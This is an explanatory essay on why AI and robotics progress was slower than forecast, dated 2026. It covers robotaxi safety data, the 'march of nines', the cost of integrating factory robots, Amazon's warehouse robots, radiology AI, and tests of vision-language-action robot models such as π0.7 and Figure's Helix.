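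The safety record is much better than the finances. In early 2023 Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles with no one at the wheel. By June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million such miles in five areas. Waymo compares them with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off (357 fewer). This implies about 3 serious-injury or worse crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

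Waymo made this comparison itself, so it should be read with some caution. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, but also that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash reports. Choosing a fair human benchmark is difficult, but even if Waymo's were twice as high as it should be, the corrected figure for human drivers would be about 29 serious crashes, still far more than Waymo's 3.

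The record is much less informative about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. More than ten years after the first promises, Waymo has only now driven about the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock gave as the minimum, and that minimum assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the RAND calculation counts deaths regardless of fault.

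When the software can't work out what to do, these cars still stop and get advice from a remote worker. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California from July to September 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 204 miles. That is far less often than the Times reported for Cruise, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of help. If each stop took two minutes of a worker's time, an average of two or three workers would be busy at once across the state. At ten minutes each, the average would be about a dozen. Waymo needs more remote workers on duty than that to handle busy periods, and other staff to clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

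A car that needs help every 204 miles can still be very reliable at avoiding injuries. Waymo's engineers reached a low crash rate partly by letting the car stop safely when it couldn't handle a situation. As long as the car could usually detect those situations, the engineers only had to make dangerous failures rare. This approach is harder to apply to a robot carrying hot soup, because stopping halfway may also spill it.

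Driverless cars can evidently crash less often without becoming less dependent on remote help. Remote help stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, while collisions fell from 291 to 201 despite 18% more driving. California counts any contact as a collision, however minor.

Tesla is further behind. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and later began running some cars without one. By early September 2026, its cars had driven more than a million miles without a supervisor on board, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo passed a million such miles three and a half years earlier.

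In July Tesla had described its first 380,000 such miles as free of "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if that meant no crashes at all, the distance is too short to prove much. By the RAND formula, it would rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash rates more than about four times the human rate of around 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

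Since then the news has been worse. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater built to drive itself, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). This count means little without knowing the mileage and who was at fault. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article highly critical of Tesla, argues from federal reports that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles driven, and counts five interventions by remote operators. Tesla has shown that its cars can drive with no one inside, but it does not yet have evidence like Waymo's that they are safer than human drivers.

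### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, whose 5.1% error rate had become the human standard for ImageNet, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one of Google's cars had driven him around Palo Alto in about 2014. He said the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close.

Karpathy now describes what followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. The gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure does serious harm, and he expects a wide gap for software that has to be secure too.

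One simple model gives this result. If engineers remove a fixed share of the remaining failures each year, the failure rate after t years is

f(t) = f(0) × e^(−kt)

where k measures how fast they work. Cutting the rate tenfold always takes ln(10)/k years, whether it starts at 10% or at 0.01%. A team that halves its failures every year needs 3.3 years for each nine.

The work tends to get harder as fewer failures remain. Early failures share common causes, so one repair, such as a better response to low sun, prevents many of them. Later failures tend to have separate and stranger causes, which engineers have to find before they can fix them. In 100,000 miles of driving, a problem that occurs every 1,000 miles turns up about a hundred times, while one that occurs every 100,000 miles turns up about once. Each nine therefore costs the same as the last only if the team can get roughly ten times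 as much driving or simulation for the same money. By this reasoning, Karpathy's rule may even be optimistic.

The rate of two or three nines every five years is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and he was not sure how many nines Tesla had gained. Still, its rough size is plausible. Suppose a demonstration car makes a serious mistake every 10 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so matching them takes about 4.7 nines. At the engineer's rate, that would take 8 to 12 years, though a different guess about the demonstration car's error rate would move the estimate by a few years. Google's project took 11 years, from 2009 to 2020, to open a driverless service to the public.

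Steady progress of this kind pays off unevenly. A taxi still needs a driver whether someone has to take the wheel every 1,000 miles or every 10,000. The company saves the driver's wage only when it can safely leave the seat empty. Waymo's 25-fold growth in two years came after it reached this point, so it is a good example of a payoff threshold. The threshold was known in advance, at least roughly, because the crash rate of human drivers was the obvious standard.

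Karpathy doubts that the march is over. He told Patel that Waymo still had few cars and that making them profitable would be a "slog". He also suspected that companies had moved human drivers out of sight rather than removing them, though he admitted he didn't know how Waymo worked. The California figures suggest that suspicion was too strong, at least for Waymo in 2026, because a car that gets help every 204 miles does nearly all of its own driving.

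### Seeing, predicting and planning

This leaves open whether reliability was a separate bottleneck. Perception may have been good enough by 2015, leaving engineers to remove rare faults from every part of the system. Or perception may still have been partly unsolved, with cars unreliable mostly because they misinterpreted unusual scenes.

Patel put a version of the perception argument to Karpathy, suggesting that much of the decade went into building robust perception and enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Today's general-purpose AI models already have these abilities, he reasoned, so new uses of AI should not need another ten years. Karpathy agreed that the models generalize better, but said they were still fallible and had many gaps.

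Some evidence comes from the reports California requires companies to file on disengagements, the moments when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. In 2018 Subho Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois analyzed 5,328 disengagements over 1.1 million miles of testing. They attributed 64% to the systems that perceive the road and decide what to do, with about 44% due to perception and 20% to planning and control. Ordinary hardware and software faults caused most of the rest.

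Perception was therefore the largest single cause, which supports the idea that seeing remained unsolved. But even perfect perception, by removing 44% of the failures, would have let the cars go only 1 / (1 − 0.44), or about 1.8, times as far between disengagements. Each additional nine of reliability requires a factor of ten, so engineers also had to cut failures in planning, control and ordinary software, and then do it again for the next nine. This is Amdahl's law applied to failures instead of time, and it is the strongest reason to treat reliability as a problem of the whole system.

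These figures have weaknesses. Companies described the causes in their own words, test drivers often took over before anything went wrong, and the cars were early prototypes. Some bad plans may also have resulted from perception errors, in which case better perception would have prevented more than 44%.

Individual crashes show how hard the causes are to separate. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The cars had detected the pickup, so this was not a failure of recognition in the ImageNet sense. Earlier that year, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco after its software misjudged how the bus's rear half would move.

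The Cruise accident in October involved both perception and planning. Engineers who reviewed it for the company found that the software had briefly detected the woman's legs but failed to keep track of her, and had classified the collision as an impact from the side. The car then pulled over, its usual response to such a collision. With better perception it would have detected that she was still there, but even without that, a more cautious plan would have kept it still until someone had checked.

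A person would call the towed truck and the jointed bus failures of understanding. If "perception" includes knowing how a truck on a hook will swing, perception did remain unsolved, but that is far more than labeling photographs. Waymo was already carrying the public without drivers in Phoenix in 2020, after years of work on maps, sensors and rare cases had proved enough for one well-chosen area. General-purpose models with this broader understanding were not yet available. This weakens the case a single-bottleneck theorist could argue, that such understanding was the missing piece all along and that these models have recently supplied it.

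The theory may better explain expansion to new cities. If cars were tied to particular places because they lacked general understanding, opening a new city should now take months instead of years. Waymo went from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities by late October, fast by its earlier standards. But it had planned to add more than 20 cities during the year, and the $16 billion it raised in February may explain the pace as well as better models do.

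## Integration: why working machines did not become finished jobs

Machines usually take over one task within a job, and people still have to do the rest. A self-driving taxi, for example, needs people to clean it, charge it and fetch it when it breaks down. Someone also has to fit the machine into the workplace, which engineers call integration. This work covers equipment, software, safety, staff, law and cost, and it can keep a machine that works well from replacing anyone.

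People disagree about whether integration was a separate bottleneck. It may be slow because workplaces are complicated, in which case smarter machines would not have helped much, or because the machines can't adapt to a workplace as a new employee does.

### What a factory pays for besides the robot

Suppose a small factory wants a robot arm to load metal parts into a milling machine. The arm arrives without a gripper, so engineers choose or build one that suits the part. They also build a fixture to hold every part in the same position, because a robot that follows fixed instructions will miss a part that is out of place. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) is based on interviews with nine robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes. One manufacturer said that a new part often means redesigning the whole work area around the gripper.

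Next, the robot needs a signal that the machine's door is open before it reaches in. One robot maker counted 17 to 20 programming languages and protocols in use, most of them proprietary, so engineers often have to write and test the connection between robot and machine for each installation.

The safety assessment covers the part and the tools as well as the arm. Collaborative arms stop when they touch a person and may not need a cage, but they are still dangerous when holding sharp metal. One company in the interviews used collaborative arms almost exclusively and kept them all behind Plexiglass for this reason.

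Engineers must then plan for exceptions, such as a part that slips or arrives upside down. One manufacturer said that a small change by a supplier or in the factory's lighting often broke its whole vision system. The factory also has to train operators and keep spare parts. Carmakers expect a robot to run around the clock for at least seven years. If the product changes, the outside engineers may have to come back, which costs so much that some companies throw their robots away when a production line closes.

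All this can take months, and the site may change in the meantime. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project in which engineers had to change their design because a pole now stood in the robot's path.

The robot usually accounts for less than half the cost of a working installation. *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems* (Soska, 2010) puts it at about 25% of the total, so an $80,000 robot might need another $200,000 to go into production. A robot maker in the 2020 interviews said integration costs four to five times as much as the robot, which would make the robot less than a fifth of the total. *Industrial Robot Integration*, a guide from the engineering firm LANPDT, gives 30% to 40% for the arm and its controller, 25% to 35% for controls and programming, and 10% to 15% for fixtures. Most of these figures come from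 people who sell robots or engineering, and they don't all count the same things, but by any of these estimates most of the cost would remain even if the robot were free.

### When a robot pays for itself

The time a robot takes to pay for itself, in years, is roughly

T = C / (n × W × (s × u − a) − R)

C is the cost of the installed robot, R is its yearly running cost, and n is the number of shifts it works each day. W is the yearly cost of one worker on one shift. s is the robot's speed relative to a person's, u is its uptime (the share of each shift it runs), and a is the share of each shift a person spends tending it.

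A hypothetical installation costs $200,000, of which $70,000 is the arm. A worker earns $25 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, and taxes and benefits add 30%, so W is $65,000. The robot works two shifts at 80% of a person's speed with 90% uptime, and somebody spends a quarter of each shift loading it and clearing jams. Running costs are $15,000 a year, in line with the 10% to 12% of equipment cost given in HowToRobot's *Robot price*. The robot then saves $46,100 a year and pays for itself in 4.3 years.

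| Change to this example | Years to pay back |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| The arm is free | 2.8 |
| The robot is as fast as a person | 2.9 |
| Uptime rises from 90% to 99% | 3.6 |
| Nobody has to tend it | 2.5 |
| Tending takes half of each shift | 14.7 |
| It works one shift instead of two | 12.9 |
| The worker earns $18 an hour | 6.9 |

Whether the robot pays for itself depends mainly on how much tending it needs. If a person spends half of a single shift tending it, the robot loses $700 a year even if the whole installation was free. Soska has in mind a payback of two years or less, and none of these changes achieves that alone. A free arm that needs no tending would pay back in about 1.7 years.

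The number of shifts matters almost as much, which favors large companies with steady orders. The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought* analyzed a US government survey for 2023, in which 8.3% of manufacturers used robots. Among firms of all kinds that considered robots applicable to their business, about 19% of those with one to four employees used them, compared with 79% of those with 25,000 or more. The gap was smaller for specialized software, at 78% and 92%. The article attributes the difference to the cost of fitting a robot to one particular room. That is plausible, though the figures for the largest firms rest on few responses. Small workshops also tend to make many different parts in small numbers, which robots handle badly, so the robots' limited abilities may explain some of the difference.

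Practice can lower these costs. In testimony to Congress, the economist Susan Helper (2026) quoted the head of the robot company Formic as saying that it had cut deployment costs by about 60%, mostly through experience at more than 100 sites. Its engineers had learned where grippers and cameras tend to fail, and then built their own cheaper robot.

### Baxter

Rodney Brooks, who doubted the robot forecasts of 2015, had himself tried to make robots easy to install. He co-founded Rethink Robotics in 2008, and in 2012 the company introduced Baxter, a two-armed robot with built-in cameras and an animated face. Baxter could work beside people without a cage, and users could teach it a new task without a programmer. It was also cheap for its kind. According to ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, Baxter's one-armed successor, Sawyer, cost about $26,000 with accessories, while arms from the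 Danish company Universal Robots started closer to $50,000.

*Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (Crowe, 2018) reports that Rethink had sold only about 1,000 robots by September 2015, a good portion of them to universities. Universal had sold more than 8,000 by the end of that year. Universal had started earlier, but it sold over 3,000 in 2015 alone. One distributor sold no Rethink robots in its first year of trying, then switched to Universal and sold one in the first week. Rethink closed in October 2018 after raising $149.5 million.

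The main fault was in the joints. In most robot arms, a motor turns each joint through stiff gears. Rethink added a spring, which softened collisions and let the robot estimate force from how far the spring had bent. It also let the company use cheaper motors and gears. But the springs made the arms imprecise and hard to control at speed. A metalworking company in Michigan bought two Baxters to load its machines, and its staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting because the robots missed their target positions.

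Rethink had also misjudged what customers would pay for. Manufacturers seldom rearranged their production lines, so they gained little from a robot that was quick to retrain. The robot's closed design made other companies' grippers hard to attach, and a plant in Alabama had to have a local machine shop make one. Universal sold only the arm and made it easy to add other companies' grippers and cameras.

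Baxter's failure is evidence against the idea that the main thing factories lacked was robots that could see and were easy to program. Universal's arms came without cameras and outsold Baxter many times over. Baxter's failure is weaker evidence that integration was to blame, because the robot was often not good enough at the task itself. People have springy arms like Baxter's, but they move them accurately by watching and feeling what they do. With control that good, Baxter's cheap hardware might have been sufficient.

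### Amazon's million robots

Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012, had adapted the workplace to a simple robot instead. According to ASME's *The Proving Grounds*, workers in a typical warehouse spend about three quarters of their time walking and a quarter picking products. A Kiva robot, which looks like a large footstool on wheels, drives under a half-ton shelf, lifts it and carries it to a worker. It navigates by bar-coded stickers on the floor in an area closed to people, so it doesn't have to recognize products or avoid pedestrians.

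If walking takes 75% of a warehouse worker's time, then by Amdahl's law, eliminating it lets each worker handle up to four times as many items (1 / 0.25), even if no robot grasps a product. But the customer has to rebuild the warehouse. Quiet Logistics, an early user, spent more than $10 million and configured its entire building around the robots. A person still had to go in and pick up anything that fell off a shelf.

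Amazon had around 50,000 of these robots a few years after the purchase, and about 750,000 robots of all kinds in 2023, according to Silicon Canals. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in June 2025. The newest official count, from an October 2026 interview with Scott Dresser of Amazon's robotics division, is still "more than a million". Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, guesses the total may be as high as 1.5 million.

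Most of these machines only move things. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports from the same interview that Amazon has only a few thousand arms that can grasp products or packages, and that people take over when its newest arms fail to get a product off the shelf. Amazon plans to more than double the number of arms in 2026. But it announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*.

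Amazon still has more than 1.5 million employees, and GeekWire put the number in its warehouses at about 1.2 million in 2025. These warehouse workers pick products, stock shelves, pack orders and repair robots. Amazon's highly automated site in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

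The fleet has probably saved a lot of labor. Silicon Canals cites an average of about 670 workers per Amazon warehouse in 2025, the lowest in 16 years. But the remaining work is more repetitive. ifeng's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) describes a study that found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind repetitive movement causes.

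### Radiology

Radiologists read X-rays and other medical scans, so much of their work resembles image classification and needs no robot. If better image labeling could automate any whole job, it should have automated radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had built AlexNet with his students, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*.

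The software soon did well on tests. CheXNet, a 2017 network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

Demand for radiologists rose anyway. American training programs offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average income was $520,000, up 48% since 2015, though inflation accounts for much of the increase. Smithsonian magazine reported in 2026 that the number of radiologists was still growing.

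One reason is that interpreting images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software did all the interpreting, a radiologist could handle at most 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, times as many patients. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans, so the share may be higher today.

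Demand also tends to grow when scans become faster. After switching from film to digital images in the early 2000s, a Vancouver hospital found that its radiologists became 98% more productive at reading CT scans. But the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008. Another 60% rise would use up the 1.56-fold gain and leave radiologists with as much work as before.

The software was also less capable than its test scores suggested. Most models look for a single finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. Because hospitals use different scanners and settings, a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Of the models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about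 a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

Law and insurance are separate obstacles. To sell software that works without a doctor, a company must show the FDA that the software will refuse scans it can't handle. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Some companies take on this risk themselves. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is allowed to work without a doctor, and its maker promises to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they follow the instructions.

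Payment rules can speed adoption as well as slow it. In 2001 Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, began paying radiologists $7 extra per screening for computer-aided reading of mammograms. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of mammograms, although a study of 430,000 screenings had linked it to 20% more biopsies but no increase in cancers found. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

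By 2026 some hospital executives thought regulation was the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this, but acknowledges that about half of US radiologists now use AI in some way. Another hospital executive, David Lubarsky, said AI is right 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients whose scans are essentially negative, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*. That figure is little evidence of safety, because a program that called every scan normal would score 100% on negative scans and miss every tumor.

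### Slow adoption or missing ability

These cases fit a common view that useful technology spreads slowly because institutions adapt slowly. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a similar argument, and adds that London still pays Underground train drivers about twice the national median, decades after machines could have done at least part of their work.

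Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, rejects this view for AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls blaming slow adoption "cope", an excuse for abilities the models lack. He borrows an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, so equally capable AI should too. Patel thinks such AI would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy a version that already worked well.

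Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had to judge whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was ordinary image classification, which a network could easily learn. Patel thinks this reply overlooks that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and that each job contains many such small tasks. It would not be worth training a network for every one, whereas a person learns them from a little feedback.

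This matters for single-bottleneck theories because, if Patel is right, many seemingly separate integration problems come from one missing ability, and supplying it could solve many of them together.

The factory example partly supports him. Custom fixtures and programming make up roughly 40% of an installation's cost by LANPDT's figures, and a robot that learned like a person might need neither. It also wouldn't need anyone to tend it. The cost would fall from $200,000 to about $115,000, and the payback time on two shifts from 4.3 years to 1.5. That is a bigger improvement than any single change in the table. But the factory would still have to pay for the arm, gripper and safety equipment, and on one shift the robot would take 3.6 years to pay for itself.

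Patel's explanation accounts well for why people still pick products at Amazon. The company has the money, the engineers and a strong reason to automate this work, so it most likely hasn't because its robot arms aren't good enough. The explanation fits the mobile robots less well, because Kiva's robots already worked in 2012 and Amazon still took 13 years to deploy a million robots. Some of that growth followed the growth of Amazon's business, but factories also had to make the machines and builders had to prepare the warehouses. Software can spread faster because copying it costs almost nothing.

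In radiology, the obstacles are split more evenly between missing abilities and outside barriers such as licensing. Some programs do poorly at unfamiliar hospitals or look for only one disease, and Patel's story about the slides describes these missing abilities well. But the comparison with immigrants fails here, because a fully trained radiologist who moves to the United States usually has to pass exams and often repeat years of supervised training before practicing independently. If licensing can delay a capable person that long, it can delay capable software too. The mammogram program, however, spread quickly despite being of little use, so neither fast nor slow adoption is a good measure of ability.

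Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He does not expect a sudden jump when it arrives, because he thinks the first versions will be weak and competitors will soon copy them. He estimated in 2025 that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He also acknowledged that people keep solving what they had thought were the last bottlenecks, such as general understanding and reasoning, and then find that most jobs still need a person.

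## Robots built on general-purpose AI models, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, language models had learned from much of the text on the web, and vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, could describe a kitchen and explain what a colander is for. People had long said that robots lacked this kind of common sense. Engineers could now connect these models to robot arms, which allowed a second test of the idea that robots were missing only one thing. If that thing was general knowledge, existing arms should soon have started doing useful work.

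In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to choose actions for robots from its sister project Everyday Robots. SayCan gave the model a list of skills the robot already had, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. When someone reported a spilled drink, the language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and another network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. SayCan multiplied the two estimates and chose the skill with the highest result. On 101 instructions, the system chose a sensible series of steps 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. The language model improved only the planning, because engineers still had to train every skill separately.

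RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2023, used one network both to answer questions about pictures and to move a robot. It was trained on web pictures and text and on demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded in an office kitchen over 17 months. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. The web training let the robot apply the reaching and grasping it had learned from the demonstrations to many more things, but its developers acknowledged that this training had not given it any new movements.

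Later that year, researchers from 34 laboratories pooled more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robots in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. A network trained on the mixture succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots. Recordings from one arm could therefore help train another, which made the shortage of robot data look easier to overcome.

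### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes how the American company Physical Intelligence built a recent one.

The developers started with an existing vision-language model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with about 4 billion weights. This kind of model cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch and each word into a list of numbers, and processes the lists together. Before any robot training, it can already connect the word "mug" with pictures of mugs.

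Next, people demonstrate tasks by teleoperation. At every moment t the software records an observation o, which consists of the camera images and the positions of the joints, and the movement a that the person made. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

maximize the average of log π_θ(a_t, …, a_(t+H) | o_(t−T), …, o_t, C)

Here π_θ is the probability that the network assigns to a series of movements, and C is the prompt, for example "open the fridge door". The network uses the last T moments to predict a chunk of upcoming movements. The robot usually carries out only the first part of a chunk before the network predicts a new one from fresh images, so the robot can correct small errors before they grow.

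A language model outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so to control a robot it needs movements expressed as tokens. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and used the number of the step as the token. If a robot hand can move up to 5 centimeters left or right at a time, each step is about 0.4 millimeters wide, and a movement of 1.2 centimeters to the right becomes token 158. This lets a network learn movements the same way it learned text, but it is slow, because two arms with seven joints each, moving 50 times a second, would need 700 tokens a second. In January 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced FAST, a compressed code that made training five times faster.

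The alternative is to output a continuous stream of motion. In π0.7 a smaller network with 860 million weights, the "action expert", does this by a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk of movements a with random noise ε:

x = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ε

The share τ varies between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture x and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movement. In use, the software starts from pure noise and turns it into a smooth movement by taking several small steps in the predicted direction.

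Flow matching is more complicated than predicting the movement directly, but it helps when a task has several good solutions. If half the demonstrators moved the arm to the left of a vase and half to the right, a network that predicts the average movement will hit the vase. A network trained with flow matching will move the arm to one side or the other, depending on the random noise it starts from.

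π0.7 uses both kinds of output. The large network trains on tokens, and the action expert reads its internal results, but the action expert's errors do not change the large network's weights. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, also combines networks of different speeds. Figure's *Helix* describes a fast network that sends 200 commands a second while a slower one interprets the scene and the instruction. Its successor has a third layer for whole-body control, which learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

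A robot that only imitates people inherits their slowness and gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Developers therefore also let robots attempt real tasks and improve by reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence did this with π\*0.6 in November 2025, training separate versions for jobs such as making espresso. π0.7 then learned from recordings of such attempts, including bad ones. People scored each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and software added the attempt's duration. An operator can prompt the model to work fast and at quality 5. When Ai and colleagues left out either the labels or the robots' own attempts, performance fell on all four tasks they checked, and speed fell most.

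### New arms, new kitchens and an air fryer

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* called generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. The company used the term to mean doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Most of the important tests since then have therefore used conditions that differ from those in training.

In one test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, a heavy industrial model from Universal Robots, whose arms had outsold Baxter. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry with smaller, lighter robot arms, but never with the UR5e. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten of Physical Intelligence's most experienced operators, who had folded shirts with the small arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first steered the UR5e arms through the task. People using the small arms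 tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth, whereas π0.7 lowered the UR5e's big grippers straight down, which suits those arms better.

This is one of the most impressive results of the period, because industrial arms of a familiar type did a job nobody had trained them to do. The human score is a low standard for comparison, though, because the operators were using clumsy equipment on their first try and would have improved with practice. Almost anyone folding a shirt by hand succeeds every time.

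Changing the task is harder. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), Ai and colleagues asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had demonstrated. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, such as opening the fryer with the left hand. The team then trained a planning model on these spoken instructions, and with this planner the robot did nearly as well without that help. When the company searched its training data for air fryers, it found two recordings of its own robots closing one, plus some from an outside collection. The robot was therefore extending very limited experience, but earlier models rarely managed even that.

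π0.7 also matched the specially trained versions of π\*0.6 at espresso, laundry and assembling boxes, and it was faster than they were at laundry and boxes. In language processing, general models overtook specialized ones in a similar way.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, extends the Gemini 2.0 model to control robots. After training on thousands of extra demonstrations for each of six difficult tasks, including packing a lunch box and folding an origami fox, it succeeded 79% of the time on average. A version released that September could write out a plan before moving and transfer some skills from one type of robot to another.

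Nearly all such figures come from the companies that built the models, which also chose the tasks. Outside tests are rare and tend to show worse performance. In 2025 a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a public version of π0, Physical Intelligence's first general model, in its own laboratory. On average the robot got about 42% of the way through a task. Newer models would surely do better, but this result is reason to expect lower scores outside a developer's own tests.

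### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure ran the most demanding home test so far. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that "the holy grail for robotics is being able to generalize." The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running a new model, Helix 2.5. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels without any training in those homes.

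Figure gave no partial credit, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. To tidy a room, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A towel had to be properly folded and in the basket, and a bed needed its pillows in place and its cover flat and pulled up. A trial also counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. Figure had trained the robots on these three tasks in other places, but an AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in that training data.

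Figure's robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An identical network trained without Index, a huge collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities, completed only 9%. With 420 trials, chance could move the 56% by about five points either way, far less than the 47-point gap between the two networks.

Whole-task scoring exaggerates the jump from 9% to 56%. Suppose a robot has 14 toys to put away, each with the same independent chance of success. To clear the room 9% of the time, it must succeed with each toy 84% of the time, because 0.84^14 is about 0.09. To clear it 56% of the time, it needs 96%. Index would then have cut the failure rate per toy by a factor of about four, from 16% to 4%, which is still a large gain.

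By the same arithmetic, the robot would have to succeed with 99.93% of the toys to clear the room 99% of the time, which means cutting its failure rate per toy by a factor of nearly 60. At the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, this would take three to four and a half years.

The robots were also slow. In Figure's video, four towels took more than five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). But the robots recovered from some errors. One missed the last object on the floor, moved to a different angle and tried again.

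### What the humanoids do for a living

Companies make money from robots outside these tests, but mostly not from housework or factory work. They shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Counterpoint (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Third-quarter shipments were about equal to those for all of 2025.

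Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoids worldwide and another firm 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Everyone agrees that the number is rising fast and China dominates. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000.

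Counterpoint Research (2026) also broke down the first-half shipments by use. Multiplying its percentages by 22,000 gives a rough idea of the numbers:

| Use of humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and collecting data | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
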